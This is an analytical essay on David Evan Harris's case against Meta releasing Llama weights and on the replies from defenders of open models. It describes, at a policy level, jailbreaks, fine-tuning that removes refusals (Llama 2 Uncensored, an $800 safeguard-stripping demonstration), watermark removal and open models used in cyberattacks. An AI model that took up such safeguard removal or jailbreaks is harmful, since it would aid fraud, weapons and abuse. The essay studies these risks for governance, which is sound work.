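# David Evan Harris's critique of Meta's Llama releases and safety-team cuts

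## David Evan Harris, Meta and the first Llama models

David Evan Harris teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, and advises governments on AI policy. He worked at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, from 2018 to 2023. Since leaving, he has criticized the company over Llama, a family of language models (programs that write text, like the one behind ChatGPT) that it released between February 2023 and April 2025. Harris thinks Meta was wrong to let people download the models and run them on their own machines. He also says that Meta, like much of its industry, cut the people who worked on keeping its products safe. His time at the company is directly relevant to his criticism of the staff cuts but much less relevant to his criticism of Llama, because of the kind of work he did there.

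### From election integrity to AI policy

Harris is a social scientist by training, with a bachelor's degree in political economy from Berkeley and a master's in sociology from the University of São Paulo. From 2008 to 2018 he worked at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting nonprofit in California, where he served as research director. CITRIS's *David Evan Harris*, a biography on the website of a University of California technology research center, gives these details and the fullest list of his later work. He spent close to five years at Meta managing teams of quantitative and qualitative researchers. Their subjects included election integrity around the world, misinformation, hate speech, political violence, networks of fake accounts, and the harassment of activists, journalists and politicians. They also studied fairness and inclusion in AI, and the governance and accountability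 of AI systems.

Harris gave a shorter account to a Senate subcommittee, naming two teams in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024). Civic Integrity dealt with abuse of the company's platforms around elections and public life, and Responsible AI dealt with the fairness and governance of its AI systems. He told the senators that he had helped lead efforts to fight online election interference, protect public figures and drive research on ethical AI. *David Harris*, an author note on the law and policy site Just Security, lists him as a research manager and adds a third team, Social Impact.

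None of these accounts includes the month Harris left Meta or his reason for leaving. He had left by December 2023, when he called Meta his former employer in print, and probably by June, when he was publishing criticism of the company as a scholar affiliated with CITRIS. It is unclear whether he still worked there on February 24, the day Meta announced its first Llama model.

He is now a chancellor's public scholar at Berkeley and lectures at its Haas School of Business. As senior policy advisor to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, he helped write two state bills on deepfakes in elections. He also advises the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, on AI and elections. According to CITRIS's *David Evan Harris named top voice in AI media*, he has advised the White House and the European Commission as well. He is a different person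 from Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who also criticizes technology companies.

### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

A model's weights store what it has learned. They are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. Engineers train the model by running an enormous quantity of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, also called parameters, so a "7B" model has about seven billion.

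Training a language model is much more expensive than running it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the first Llama models, gives a training time of about 21 days on 2,048 specialized chips for the largest model. One of the smaller models, with 13 billion parameters, ran on a single chip. A file of weights therefore holds most of what the developer paid for, and copying it costs no more than a large download.

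Whoever controls a model's weights file controls the model. OpenAI keeps the weights behind ChatGPT on its own servers. People use a hosted model like this through a website or through a programming interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log it, refuse it, block the account behind it, or replace the model overnight.

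An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can then run the model privately and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. People often call such models "open-source," but strictly that term refers to software whose license lets everyone use the code as they like, and Meta's licenses carry restrictions. A company can also take an intermediate approach and give the weights only to people it has vetted, as Meta did at first.

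Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Before fine-tuning, a model only continues text, and it will continue a request for a scam letter as readily as a request for a recipe. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned such a model into a chatbot. The team first trained it on sample exchanges with good answers, including one in which the user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roasting and the answer politely declines. People then compared pairs of the model's answers and marked the better one, and the team trained other models, called reward models, to predict their choices. Finally, the team adjusted the chatbot's weights to favor answers that the reward models scored highly, and repeated the cycle.

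A chatbot's refusals therefore come from its weights, like the rest of its learned behavior. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further, for medical questions or for Portuguese, and can also train it to stop refusing. With a hosted model, the developer decides whether outsiders may fine-tune it, and on what.

### LLaMA and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA (later written Llama) in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, and that this held back work on the models' bias, toxicity and invented facts. Smaller models, it said, would let more people do this research. Meta offered LLaMA under a noncommercial license to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, and said it would approve them case by case.

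The Llama models were strong for their size. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large, on most benchmarks, and that the largest version was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described.

Meta's vetting kept the weights restricted for a week. On March 3 someone put them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down, and a link on the message board 4chan spread them further. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code. Both complied, but by then the file was circulating widely. On March 8, Guzman (2023) reported in the *Fortune* article *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would continue open research despite the leak.

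Three months later, on June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They acknowledged that open models let outside researchers find and fix faults, and keep a few large firms from controlling the field. But they accused Meta of carelessness, writing that it should have known the weights would leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They listed early uses of the model, including automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and soon took down because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators asked for answers to nine questions by June 15, including how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered giving them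 access through a programming interface instead. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

The senators inferred that a risk assessment was missing from published documents, mainly the research paper and a short model card, and their first question to Zuckerberg was what assessments Meta had made. Their test of the model also needs careful interpretation. ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son begging for money, and LLaMA wrote it. But LLaMA was a raw model without the fine-tuning that taught ChatGPT to refuse, and it would have written the same note if Meta had kept it on its own servers. Blumenthal and Hawley had a stronger argument about what happens after a release. A company that hosts its model can respond to abuse by changing it, but Meta could no longer change the copies of LLaMA that other people had.

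### Llama 2

Six weeks after the letter, Meta dropped the vetting. On July 18, 2023, in *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (Meta, 2023), the company offered the weights of Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use. Microsoft was the preferred partner, and the other distributors included Amazon and Hugging Face. Meta reported that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, for which approval had been case by case.

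This time, with Llama 2, Meta released a chat version as well as a raw one, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta's staff and outside contractors had red-teamed the chat models, attacking them with hostile prompts to find failures, and Meta used the results in fine-tuning. Human raters also judged the answers to roughly 2,000 such prompts. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only in English and that they expected their rating standards to favor their own models. They told developers to run their own safety tests before building on Llama 2. They also held back a 34-billion-parameter version because they had not had time to red-team it enough, so safety testing delayed at least one release.

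The weights came with a Responsible Use Guide that advised developers and an Acceptable Use Policy that prohibited uses including crime, misleading representations and spam, according to Engadget's *Meta and Microsoft release Llama 2*. Neither document technically restricted what users could do. Axios warned in *Meta's double-headed Llama* that Meta might struggle to enforce the policy on a model designed to run on people's own devices. Meta had tried to control who got the earlier LLaMA weights but had done little to shape what that model would write. For Llama 2, it shaped the chat model's output and let nearly anyone have the model.

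Nothing in Harris's biographies or testimony connects him with either model. The LLaMA paper lists 14 authors and the Llama 2 paper several dozen, and Harris is not among them. Such lists may omit colleagues who reviewed a model, and somebody from the Responsible AI team could have been a reviewer. But Harris did not claim any such role when he wrote about Llama 2 at length in December 2023, though it would have helped his case. He appears to have judged the releases as an outsider would, from what Meta and others had published.

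### The op-ed, the article and the testimony

Harris's first intervention was an opinion piece in the *Guardian* in June 2023, the same month as the senators' letter. CITRIS summarized the piece in a notice, saying that anyone with adequate hardware could run LLaMA and similar models without safety systems, and that people could use them to make misinformation more convincing, for instance by scripting fake videos of political candidates. Llama 2 did not yet exist, and Harris was writing about a model that Meta had meant only for approved researchers.

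Harris (2023) addressed lawmakers in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, which Tech Policy Press published on December 4, and argued that open-weight models should get no exemption from AI regulation. He chose the timing because the European Union was weighing such exemptions for its AI Act and the White House had announced a public comment process on open weights, to which he offered the article as an early submission. Officials he had been meeting in Washington and Brussels wanted to discuss this subject more than any other he had worked on.

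Harris uses his own terms, "unsecured" for open-weight models and "secured" for hosted ones, to convey a threat as well as where the weights are. But he took care to present himself as a supporter of open source. His Berkeley students had contributed some 439,000 words to Wikipedia, and the Global Lives Project, a video library of daily life that he founded in 2004, had given the Internet Archive close to 500 hours of footage. He would also let developers release a model if they could show that nobody could use it to cause harm.

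The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank where Harris is a senior fellow, republished the article as *Not Open and Shut*, and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a shortened version in January 2024. Harris was also one of fifteen contributors to *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology that treats access to models as a gradient with many steps between closed and open.

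On September 17, 2024, Harris testified before the subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley, the two senators who had written to Zuckerberg about the leak. He argued in his written statement that voluntary self-regulation does not work, that the committee's own bills already contain much of the remedy, and that it is not too late to act. He also said that his former teams at the company no longer existed, and recalled that when Facebook cut back viral videos in 2018, TikTok picked up the business. The statement does not mention Llama, but Harris attached ten documents, including the Canadian edition of his article, which contained his argument about open weights.

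## Harris's case against releasing Llama's weights

Harris made his argument most fully in the December 2023 article. He invites readers to ask ChatGPT or another hosted chatbot for help with something harmful, and predicts a polite refusal. People can jailbreak these chatbots, or trick them into answering, but he says developers can close each loophole once they learn of it. Meta cannot do that for the copies of Llama 2 on other people's machines. He then lists nine reasons bad actors will almost always be better off with an open-weight model.

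The nine points overlap considerably. Most arise because the developer can no longer see how people use the model or control how it behaves. One is that the developer cannot take back a release, and the rest of Harris's case depends heavily on this point.

### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, close accounts, and cap how much each user generates. Harris points out that when people run the model on their own machines, they are limited only by their hardware. He worries about volume as much as content, because a propagandist could produce huge numbers of messages, each tailored to its reader, and have the model answer the people who write back. He lists surveillance as a separate reason, but it follows from the same lack of limits. Someone could run a stolen database through the model to pick out likely scam victims. Releasing the weights also makes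 it harder for well-meaning developers to check a system for bias, because they need to know who uses it and how.

At Harris's Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator Blumenthal mentioned OpenAI's recent disclosure that a group linked to the Iranian government was using ChatGPT to write political content, as Hendrix recorded in *Transcript* (2024). The case illustrates the value of monitoring, because Meta would have had no records to search if the group had run Llama 2 on its own computers. However, the group had still managed to use a hosted model.

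Five of the nine reasons concern the model's behavior. People who have the weights can train away the model's refusals and also make it better at something harmful, such as spreading misinformation. Harris's example is GPT-4chan, whose creator trained an open model from the nonprofit EleutherAI to write hate speech in the style of the message board 4chan. He adds that people could use open models to remove watermarks, the signals that mark text or images as AI-made, and to get help with dangerous materials that a hosted model would refuse to give. Open models may also make hosted ones less safe, because researchers have used open models to develop jailbreaks that sometimes work on both.

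The contrast with hosted models is weaker here than Harris makes it sound. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who testified beside him, told the senators that people could jailbreak every existing AI system despite developers' efforts to prevent it. A hosted model's advantage was mainly that its developer might notice the jailbreak and respond.

Harris's evidence on dangerous materials also comes from other models. He cites testers who found significant risks in early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2, both hosted models. Touvron and colleagues reported that Llama 2 scored well below GPT-4, with 68.9% against 86.4% on a broad test of academic knowledge and 29.9% against 67.0% on a programming test. The GPT-4 findings are therefore weak evidence about Llama 2, though they are a reason to worry about later open models.

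The remaining reason is that developers cannot fix the copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Harris imagines Meta discovering that an altered version of Llama 2 could design biological weapons. Meta could fix its own copy and warn people, but it could not recall the others, so he calls the decision to release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society." No developer knows everything a new model can do at release. If the developer hosts the model, it can correct mistakes it finds later, but mistakes in open weights last as long as anyone keeps a copy. Harris therefore wants developers to demonstrate safety before a release.

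Harris cites models that remained available after attempts to remove them. People had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,500 times before Hugging Face took it down, and it could still be found elsewhere. In the Senate, he described Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Stanford researchers had reported in December 2023 that its training data included images of child sexual abuse. In 2024, while preparing an article, Harris contacted the companies involved. One of them, Runway ML, removed its copy, though he said his message might not have been the reason. Other copies stayed up on Hugging Face and another site, Civitai, and users uploaded dozens more.

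Neither example involves Llama. According to Harris, the Stable Diffusion copies stayed easy to find partly because the two sites chose to leave them up. He accepted that hosts could push a model into the hidden corners of the internet, but said that "you never get them back." Removal by hosts would be a real obstacle for a casual user, but not for an organized group that had already saved the file.

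### Groups that could not train their own model

Harris says that individuals with little skill can already do serious harm with open models, above all by making sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. But he thinks regulators should worry most about "sophisticated threat actors," meaning militaries, intelligence agencies, criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations and other groups with staff, hardware and some technical talent. These groups already operate outside the law, so Meta's license terms don't deter them.

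He puts the number of such groups at hundreds or even thousands. A few, mostly in the intelligence services and armed forces of wealthy countries, could train a powerful model themselves. He argues that the rest could not, because training can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and governments increasingly restrict sales of the best hardware. An open release gives them a model they could not have built. Harris compares this with nuclear nonproliferation, where the world cannot get rid of every weapon but it still makes sense to keep them in as few hands as possible.

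The comparison with nuclear weapons is a reasonable answer to people who say that hostile states will get powerful AI anyway. But it only supports holding back the next model, because Llama 2 could no longer be contained once Meta had put it online. Anyone can copy a file of weights, whereas a bomb requires scarce material, such as enriched uranium, that inspectors can track. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably computing hardware, and Harris proposes that cloud services and sellers of powerful AI chips check their customers' identities, as banks do.

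His argument also depends on training being too expensive for these groups, but Llama 2 cost less to train than his figures suggest. Touvron and colleagues reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for the largest version. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $3.4 million, which a large criminal syndicate could afford. The true cost was higher because it included staff, data and experiments. Even so, tens of millions of dollars seems closer to the cost of the best hosted models of 2023. A lack of expertise and chips probably did more than a lack of money to stop such groups from building their own Llama 2.

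Some of Harris's examples fit his argument poorly. He quotes a US government assessment that Russia, China and Iran would probably use AI to improve their influence operations, but large states are the most likely to have the alternatives he describes. He also cites Slovakia's close election in 2023. Before the vote, a fake recording circulated of the losing candidate discussing vote buying. Harris does not say that its makers used an open-weight model, and Llama 2 produces text, not audio. A criminal gang running scams with an open model would be a much better example, but he describes no specific case.

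### Llama 2 Uncensored

Harris's only evidence about Llama itself concerns a derivative called Llama 2 Uncensored. Its makers ignored Meta's 27-page Responsible Use Guide, removed the safety features and offered the result as a free download on Hugging Face. One of Harris's undergraduates at Berkeley told him about installing it in 15 minutes on a MacBook Pro with an older M1 processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. The student then asked it the kind of questions about violent acts that hosted chatbots normally refuse to answer, and received what Harris calls "compelling, if not fully coherent answers."

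The derivative model is good evidence that Meta's safeguards could be removed after release. The student's experience suggests that using the altered model took little skill and no special equipment.

This account is much weaker evidence of danger. It comes from one person and was passed on by someone else, and Harris does not report that anybody checked whether the answers were correct. There was also no comparison group. Measuring what the model added would have required giving the same questions to people using a search engine or a jailbroken hosted chatbot. Defenders of open models raise this problem under the name "marginal risk." Answers that are "not fully coherent" might also be useless to someone trying to act on them.

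The student is also very different from the organized groups that Harris fears most. If an undergraduate can get an unrestricted Llama 2 in 15 minutes, a group with its own engineers could presumably get one easily, but this doesn't show how much the group could do with it.

### When Harris would allow a release

Harris does not want a permanent ban on open weights. He thinks no single entity should be the gatekeeper to AI, and he wants tiers of regulation because some open models pose no threat. To address the worry that this would leave AI to a handful of companies, he suggests public computing infrastructure for others to build hosted models on, and antitrust limits on companies that shut competitors out of hardware and cloud services.

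Harris's condition for releasing a model is that nobody could use it to cause harm. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any useful language model, since a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a fraudulent one. Elsewhere in the article he gives a more workable test, which is that removing the safety features should not be significantly easier or cheaper than training a similar model from scratch.

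Even that may not be achievable, because the safeguards that developers use on hosted models do not reliably work on models with public weights, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. Developers could instead weaken a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it, but NTIA said that technical understanding of how well this works was limited. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, sets a lower bar and would allow open release if there is credible evidence that developers can effectively mitigate the risks. Meta's researchers also attached a condition when they released Llama 2, writing that open release would benefit society "when done safely." Much of the disagreement is about how much proof of safety developers should have to give the public before release.

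### The remedies, and a pause for open models only

Under Harris's proposals, developers of higher-risk models would have to register them, assess and reduce their risks, and submit to independent audits. A regulator could block a model that failed and revoke the license of a developer that repeatedly broke the rules. Developers would also be liable for negligence and for harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse," and sites like Hugging Face would share liability for models they host. Harris would also place duties on social networks and messaging services, because AI-made deception has to reach people before it can hurt them. Meta would face both sets of rules, since his list of channels includes Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

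Harris says he set out to find rules specifically for open models but came to think that nearly all the good ones should also apply to hosted models. Some of the dangers do occur in both. His examples of AI systems that deceive people are GPT-4, which is hosted, and CICERO, a system for playing the board game Diplomacy that Meta released openly. Yet his first proposal is to pause all new releases of open models but not hosted ones. The pause also has no size threshold, which seems inconsistent with his support for tiers.

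This is partly because releasing weights is irreversible. If a new law takes a year to come into force, a developer that launches a hosted model in the meantime can bring it into line afterward, but one that releases weights cannot. A pause would stop companies from releasing models that nobody could ever make compliant, which is a sound reason to treat open models differently for a while.

But Harris attaches conditions that could make the pause last much longer. Open-model developers would have to build safeguards that are hard to remove, which may not be possible for a capable model. He would also use the pause to secure the social networks, messaging services and chemical suppliers that people could use to cause harm with these models, none of which open-model developers control.

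Harris's watermark rule applies to everyone, but it would have a similar effect. He wants regulators to shut down any system that lacks robust watermarking by a deadline, and developers and hosting sites to withdraw the open ones. He says he knows of no open-model developer whose watermarks users cannot easily disable. He acknowledges that developers of hosted models would find his rules much easier to follow. The slogan "no exemptions" understates his program, which would probably have stopped most releases of capable open models, including Llama.

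### Llama 2 against Harris's thresholds

Harris proposes several criteria for higher-risk models, and a model needs to meet only one to qualify. He presents the numbers in them as a starting point that a standards body could adjust. The table applies the criteria to the smallest and largest versions of Llama 2.

| Criterion | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations in training | No, about 8.4 × 10²² | No, about 8.4 × 10²³ |
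| Training cost above $100,000 | Yes, if a chip costs over 54 cents an hour | Yes, if a chip costs over 6 cents an hour |
| More than 10 billion parameters | No | Yes |
| Better test results than current models | No, if GPT-4 is the comparison | No, if GPT-4 is the comparison |
| Highly realistic images, audio or video | No, text only | No, text only |

(Harris has a lower computing line, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It does not apply to Llama 2.)

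The operation counts come from a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Touvron and colleagues trained every size of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. The largest model has 70 billion parameters, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about 1/120 of Harris's threshold for operations. It still counts as higher risk because it has seven times as many parameters as his limit allows.

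Whether the 7B model counts as higher risk depends on the cost criterion. Its training took 184,320 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, so it passes the $100,000 threshold at any price above about 54 cents per chip-hour. At $1 an hour, it would cost about $184,000. But Meta used its own machines, and Harris does not specify how to count the cost in that case. At the 400 watts per chip that the researchers reported, the run used about 74,000 kilowatt-hours, so the electricity alone would cost about $7,400 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Any sensible accounting would include the chips, which probably makes the 7B model higher risk too, but a regulator would need to specify that.

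Harris took the 10²⁶ figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but wisely did not rely on it alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Llama 2 70B would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold too, by a factor of about 12.

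The cost criterion, by contrast, is too broad. At $100,000, it would probably subject small companies and university laboratories, as well as Meta, to registration and audits. Harris's tiers would then do little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Horses still in the barn

In his 2024 testimony, Harris told the senators that "the horses have not left the barn." This seems to conflict with his claim that nobody can take back a released model, because Llama 2 had been out for 14 months.

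Irreversibility applies to each model once it is released, while the barn in Harris's metaphor holds the models and uses still to come. Harris also gave the senators a more careful version, saying that "not all the horses" had gone and that, although the ponies were out, Congress could still rein in the Clydesdales. On this reading, irreversibility makes early action more urgent, because lawmakers cannot undo a release they fail to prevent. They still had Llama releases to prevent at the time, as Meta kept publishing new versions until April 2025.

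Halting new releases might not prevent some of the misuse Harris described, however. He predicted hundreds of thousands of chatbots spreading malicious views and automated schemes to extort people with sexual images, and criminals might build either with weights they had already downloaded. The two measures he called essential in his testimony would help more here. They would make AI companies liable for their products and require them to embed hard-to-remove data about the origin of AI-made content. But companies could add the labeling only to new models, not to copies that other people already have.

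## How Meta and other defenders of open models answered

Meta does not appear to have replied to David Evan Harris by name about Llama. The closest thing to a reply is what its executives said to other people who made much the same criticism. Academics made a more careful case for open weights, asking how much more harm people could do with a released model than they already could without it.

### Nick Clegg on "quite stupid" models

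In July 2023, the week Llama 2 came out, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the company's open models were nowhere near the AI people feared, one that could think for itself and reproduce itself. In many ways they were "quite stupid," he said, as The Irish Times reported in *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). Wendy Hall, co-chair of a British government review of AI, had compared the release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb, which Clegg called "complete hyperbole." He said people were already releasing open models all the time, so companies were not deciding whether such models should exist. He also said that 350 people had spent several months stress-testing Meta's models, and that openness lets outsiders find flaws.

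Clegg was right that Llama 2 was limited, but even a limited model can write scam letters. Harris was mostly worried about people misusing a model rather than a model acting on its own. Clegg's defense also gets weaker with each more capable model Meta releases.

The stress tests covered the model as Meta shipped it, but someone who downloads the weights can change them, as the makers of Llama 2 Uncensored did.

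Clegg's point about outsiders is better, though it applies only partly to models. When someone finds a bug in an open-source program, the maintainers fix it and users install the update. Outsiders can also find flaws in Llama 2, and Meta can fix them in its next model, but a scammer using Llama 2 has no reason to switch to the new one.

### Zuckerberg and the $800 experiment

Zuckerberg faced a more specific challenge at a Senate forum on AI on September 13, 2023. In his prepared opening, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), he agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that his team had stripped the safety controls off Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the altered model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that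 information on the internet, according to accounts in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper. Tristan Harris reportedly disagreed, saying that the model's guidance was more detailed than what was available elsewhere.

Llama 2 falls far short of David Evan Harris's proposal that removing a model's safeguards should not be much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, training the smallest Llama 2 cost about $370,000 and the largest about $3.4 million. Training therefore cost between 460 and 4,300 times the $800 figure for removing the safeguards, depending on which version the team used.

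The exchange is much weaker evidence on whether the model was dangerous. Neither man compared what people could do with Llama 2 to what they could do with a search engine. The danger also depends on whether the instructions were correct, which reports of a private meeting cannot establish.

### Marginal risk

Zuckerberg's retort was a rough version of an argument about marginal risk, the harm an open-weight model adds beyond what people could already do with hosted models, search engines and other tools. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the scholarly case in *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, published in *Science* in October 2024. Tech Brew (2024), which interviewed Bommasani, described the paper as a clear-eyed look at how much marginal risk open models pose compared with closed ones.

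Some of the same researchers had explained how to measure this added risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* earlier that year. To assess email fraud, for example, a researcher would first establish how much fraud criminals can commit without the model, and how much of it spam filters and banks already stop. The researcher would then estimate how much the model adds and how easily the existing defenses could adapt. Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues found that research on misuse was generally not good enough to answer these questions.

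Harris and these researchers agree on many of the facts. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that developers of open models cannot withdraw them and have little ability to monitor their use. But they disagree with Harris about who bears the burden of proof. He puts it on the developer, while the marginal-risk test requires people who want restrictions to show that the model adds risk.

The test weakens the Berkeley student's story, which lacked any such comparison, and Harris's fears about election misinformation, since people could produce false stories cheaply before language models existed. But it supports his concern about sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, because open image generators clearly made these easier to produce, while hosted ones could block such requests. That evidence is about models like Stable Diffusion, though, and Llama 2 writes only text.

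Bommasani and colleagues also warned that rules can burden open developers more than closed ones even when they apply to everyone. Their examples included liability for what other people do with a model and requirements to watermark its output, both of which Harris proposes. Harris sees the heavier burden as a consequence of the extra danger of open weights, whereas these researchers think it needs to be justified with evidence.

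Marginal risk has its own weakness because the baseline moves. Once a company has released one capable model, each later one adds only a little to what people can already do, so every release could pass the test while the total danger grew a great deal. The baseline also never falls, because nobody can take back released weights. A regulator using this test would need to assess the whole series of releases as well as each new model.

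### The missing wave of LLaMA misuse

The leak of the first LLaMA model in March 2023 was an early test of both sides' claims. Within days, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that they did not expect a tidal wave of disinformation. They argued that false stories were already cheap to write, and that the hard part of an influence operation was getting people to see and believe them.

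They seem to have been right about 2023. When Harris published his long article that December, LLaMA had been circulating for nine months, and he described no disinformation campaign that used it.

This evidence is good on disinformation but weaker on other kinds of misuse. A disinformation campaign has to reach the public, so a very large one would probably have been noticed even if nobody could tell which model wrote the messages. A criminal who plans a fraud with a model at home does nothing the public would see.

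### Who controls the models

Defenders of open weights also worry about who will hold power if companies keep their models on their own servers. Harris counts a developer's control over a hosted model as a safety feature, but his opponents consider that control a danger in itself, particularly if most people come to depend on a few models.

People were debating whether to release AI models openly well before Harris's article. The day after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Mozilla published an open letter signed by dozens of technologists and researchers, according to New America's *Responsible Use* (2023). The signers argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that tight private control is a poor way to protect society. Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) described a polarized reaction when Zuckerberg said in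 January 2024 that Meta would keep releasing powerful models.

In June 2026, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu's *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* pointed to a recent action in Washington that prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models. A government can do this when models are hosted, but it could not have cut off people who already had the weights.

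Defenders also argue that open models are easier to scrutinize. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, and publish results its developer would dislike. Harris complains that researchers use open models to develop jailbreaks for hosted ones, but developers of hosted models can use the same research to find what to fix.

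Harris's answer to concentration is public computing infrastructure and antitrust limits. These would spread ownership, but users of hosted models would still depend on whoever ran the servers. They would also probably take many years, while his pause on open releases would start immediately.

### NTIA, and the case for waiting

Harris and Meta came closest to arguing in the same forum when NTIA asked for comments on open weights. Harris offered his article to that process, and Meta (2024) sent a submission in March 2024 that emphasized the benefits of open models. Meta said open models let developers build things that would otherwise cost too much, and that US agencies were already using Llama 2 to improve their services. It also said the United Nations and governments in poorer countries saw open models as a way to extend public services.

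NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that point, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds, and act if the risks grew. NTIA effectively rejected the immediate pause Harris wanted, but it did not settle his broader worry or give Meta the lasting assurance that open developers wanted.

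Some researchers who took Harris's worry seriously had also thought the danger would come from future models. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release had usually done more good than harm. But they thought the risks of some highly capable models likely to arrive soon could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not release those weights, at least at first. They suggested other ways to get many of the benefits, such as giving outside researchers special access. On this view, Harris's worry was sound but premature for Llama 2.

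In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published in AI Frontiers in August 2025, Ben Brooks argued that if frontier models are to become critical technology, openness should be the default even for them. He acknowledged that capable models could help with cyberattacks and dangerous information, but he objected to letting uncertainty about these risks keep open models permanently behind. His position is hard to reconcile with Seger's, because the risks of the newest and most capable models are the least understood.

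### Cyberattacks with open models in 2026

By late 2026, cyberattacks offered a better test of Harris's predictions than anything available in 2023. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks." Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illicit resellers. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

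This supports Harris's important prediction that criminals would use open models and that volume would matter as much as content. Both now seem to be happening. How much open models add to the risk is much less clear. Some attackers managed with resold access, so some of these attacks would still have happened without open models, though perhaps fewer and at a higher price. The finding is also very weak evidence about Llama, because by fall 2026 attackers could choose from many open models that were much stronger than the last Llama.

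Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to reduce this kind of misuse by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, The Next Web reported in October 2026 ("Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills"). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

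Weakening a model in this way should be harder to reverse than teaching it to refuse, because a user would have to supply the missing knowledge. That makes it one of the few safeguards that could meet Harris's conditions for an open release. The Kimi result suggests the method does not yet work well enough to prevent hacking, perhaps because hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which developers want to keep. But the result is a score on one test and does not measure the damage people have done with the model. It also cannot show that Llama 2, which was far worse at programming, was dangerous in 2023.

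The dispute over future models has also sharpened. In August 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Supporters argued that bad people would get such models regardless, and that good people could use them for defense. The post noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, a problem the letter apparently did little to address. Anthropic, which did not sign, said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities," which is close to Harris's condition.

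### The Chinese lead

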